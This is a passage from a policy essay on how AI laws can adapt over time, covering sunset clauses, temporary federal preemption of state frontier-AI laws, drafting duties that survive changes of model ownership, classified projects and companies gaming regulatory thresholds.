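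Legislators may also renew a temporary law out of habit, or because nobody wants the blame for ending it. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause is more useful if the law also requires an independent body to publish an evaluation well before the deadline. But evaluators can't force legislators to read the evaluation, and a government that relies on a power will seldom want to give it up.

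A temporary law can also have permanent effects. The legal scholar Frank Fagan showed in *After the Sunset* that a law can keep influencing people after it expires, for instance through investments they made while it was in force. If a law allowed AI laboratories to publish the weights of powerful models for two years, copies would remain in circulation after the permission ended.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguished sunset clauses from trial rules, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can learn whether to extend them. A government could, for example, require human approval of AI decisions in half of a country's hospitals and compare the results with the other half. Lawmakers can learn a lot about common and reversible harms this way, but little about frontier developers, because there are too few developers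 to compare and the worst harms are rare.

Differences between states are also less informative than they seem. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. The leading companies operate in both states, so they will probably prepare every report within 72 hours, and nobody will learn how the longer deadline would have worked.

### What follows a temporary preemption

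The draft Great American AI Act would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave state laws on the use of AI in place. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Such a pause could preserve or destroy option value, depending on what is in force during the three years and what happens at the end.

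By contrast, the ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Its supporters later called it a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, objected that it would replace state laws "with nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection.

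The 2026 draft would replace the state laws with federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists these as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Some go further than the state laws, since neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Federal fines could also reach $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn the present floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

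The case for a federal ceiling on state rules depends partly on how likely new evidence is to justify stricter ones. Suppose, for illustration, that state rules are worth 10 a year and federal duties that preempt them are worth 12. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that new evidence after the first year will make stricter rules worth another 20 a year, and that the states would then adopt them but Congress would not. Over three years, leaving the states free is worth 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 40, and preemption with federal duties is worth 36. A moratorium on state rules with no federal duties is worth nothing. Preemption with federal duties is better than leaving the states free only if the chance of such evidence is below 15%.

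How the preemption ends matters as much as the duties. In the official summary, only the preemption has a three-year limit. If the federal duties continued, states could build on them from the fourth year, and Congress would have lost little by trying a single national rule. SB 53 applies except where federal law preempts it, so its duties would presumably resume without a new vote. California's yearly review could continue during the preemption because it places no duty on developers, so the state would have up-to-date definitions ready when the preemption ended. In the example, each three-year extension would lose another 15, the expected value of the stricter rules that states could have added.

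Congress is quite likely to extend preemption when it expires. In 1998 it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. By then an industry had grown up under the ban and had reason to defend it. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the 2026 draft, praised it for ensuring that Congress "remains engaged" as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). A deadline will bring Congress back to the subject, but AI companies that benefit from preemption would have the same reason to defend it as the internet industry had to defend the tax ban.

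California's SB 53 contains a better model for sharing power between state and federal governments. A state office may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict, and must withdraw that permission if it no longer is. Congress could similarly preempt state laws only while federal auditors were at work. That would protect companies from conflicting rules without leaving a gap in oversight if the federal agency lost its budget.

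### Drafting for owners nobody can name

Both state laws apply to a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with the required amount of computing. If a bankrupt laboratory sold its weights to a firm that had never trained a model, the buyer could offer the model to millions of people without clearly being a frontier developer under either law. The EU's Act covers more of the possible owners, since it applies to importers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems as well as to developers.

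A law written before a model's future owners are known could bind whoever trains a covered model, changes its training, or runs it on more than a set amount of computing power. Its duties would survive a sale, merger or bankruptcy. The computing threshold would exempt a student running a single copy but cover a company serving millions of customers with someone else's model.

The law would also have to bind public bodies. New York's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government project falls outside it. The act also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that New York supports. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could relieve a supplier of some duties without owning any shares in it. States cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, so Congress would have to write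 this part of the law.

A regulator needs to know when ownership changes, and New York's law helps with this more than most. Large developers must file a statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, so the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed with the US government would probably appear. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, though federal securities law already requires most of its large shareholders to disclose their stakes.

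The greater weakness of a trigger based on share ownership is that an emergency order, a golden share or a defence contract can shift control without changing the list of shareholders. A better rule would require notice before anyone new gains the power to alter the model's training or overrule its operator. The regulator would then have time to object, or at least to learn who will hold that power.

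A law can attach duties to a model's weights that bind every later owner, much as a conservation easement binds every later owner of a piece of land. The seller could remain liable for the model until the buyer had registered and accepted the same security and reporting duties. Easements work because land can't be moved and a public register lists its owner. This approach would work less well for open-weight models, because copies can be kept anywhere and hardly anyone who downloads one will register.

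The last good time to impose a duty on the publisher of an open-weight model is therefore just before publication. California and New York count making a model available for copying as deployment, so the publisher must issue a transparency report by then, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to publish the model.

Classified state projects pose a different problem, because the regulator may not know they exist. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Congress could require any secret project above a computing threshold to report to legislators with security clearances, and forbid officials to spend money on one that did not. Congress already has a similar arrangement for covert operations abroad, but the president may limit notice of the most sensitive ones to eight congressional leaders. Those leaders cannot discuss what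 they know, even with their own experts, so they would be a weak check on a project that might give the government decisive power. No drafting technique can fully solve this problem, because the law relies on the officials it is meant to restrain to disclose the project.

### Certainty, gaming and the case for firm early rules

Companies complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. The EU's postponement supports this complaint, because businesses that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money that slower rivals could put off spending. If legislators postpone deadlines often, companies learn not to prepare. However, a trigger is more predictable than having no rule until legislators pass an emergency law, provided the statute sets out in advance what will be measured and what happens when the threshold is reached. Companies can plan for a licence that starts at a known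 threshold, even if they don't know the year.

Companies may also design their products to stay outside a legal category. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that they will split up or rebrand systems to avoid thresholds and learn to look compliant while the harm moves elsewhere. The paper presents no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is obvious. SB 53 blocks two simple tricks by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's computing total and affiliates' revenue toward the developer's. A developer could still train a small model on a large one's answers and keep the small one under the threshold. Regularly updating the definitions is the natural remedy, so gaming is a better argument against fixed thresholds than against adaptive ones.

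A legislature can also disable its own trigger. In 1985 Congress passed a law that would cut federal spending automatically if the deficit exceeded yearly targets. When the targets became painful, Congress relaxed them in 1987, and it replaced the scheme in 1990. Legislators would be tempted to do the same to an AI trigger that was about to stop a popular or profitable model. The trigger would still have some value, because they would have to vote openly to disable it, whereas without one they could avoid the subject.

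Reviews can make rules stricter, though companies do sometimes use them to weaken rules, as supporters of strict rules fear. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and to reassess the rules regularly with the help of scientists. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought this forward to 1996. Chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell, which made it much easier for governments to agree. AI developers have no comparable substitute for their most capable models, so reviews of AI rules may well meet more resistance.

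Advocates of firm early rules object, more fundamentally, that adaptive schemes put off the hard decision. Legislators can take credit for a review duty or a distant starting date without agreeing on what they would forbid. SB 53's finding that more legislation may be needed later is open to this criticism, and so were the audits planned for 2030. Supporters of Sanders and Casar's permanent ban on superintelligence can argue that a clear prohibition leaves less to negotiate when the companies are richer and more influential.

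The objection is much weaker against a well-drafted trigger, which requires legislators to decide in advance how much danger justifies a licence or a ban. They may find it easier to agree before anyone knows which company or government the rule will burden. But a trigger doesn't work for a danger that nobody can measure in time. In that case, a firm rule is safer if the harm would be irreversible. Expiry dates are a poor fit for limits on how the state may use AI against its citizens, because the government those limits restrain would have to vote to renew them.
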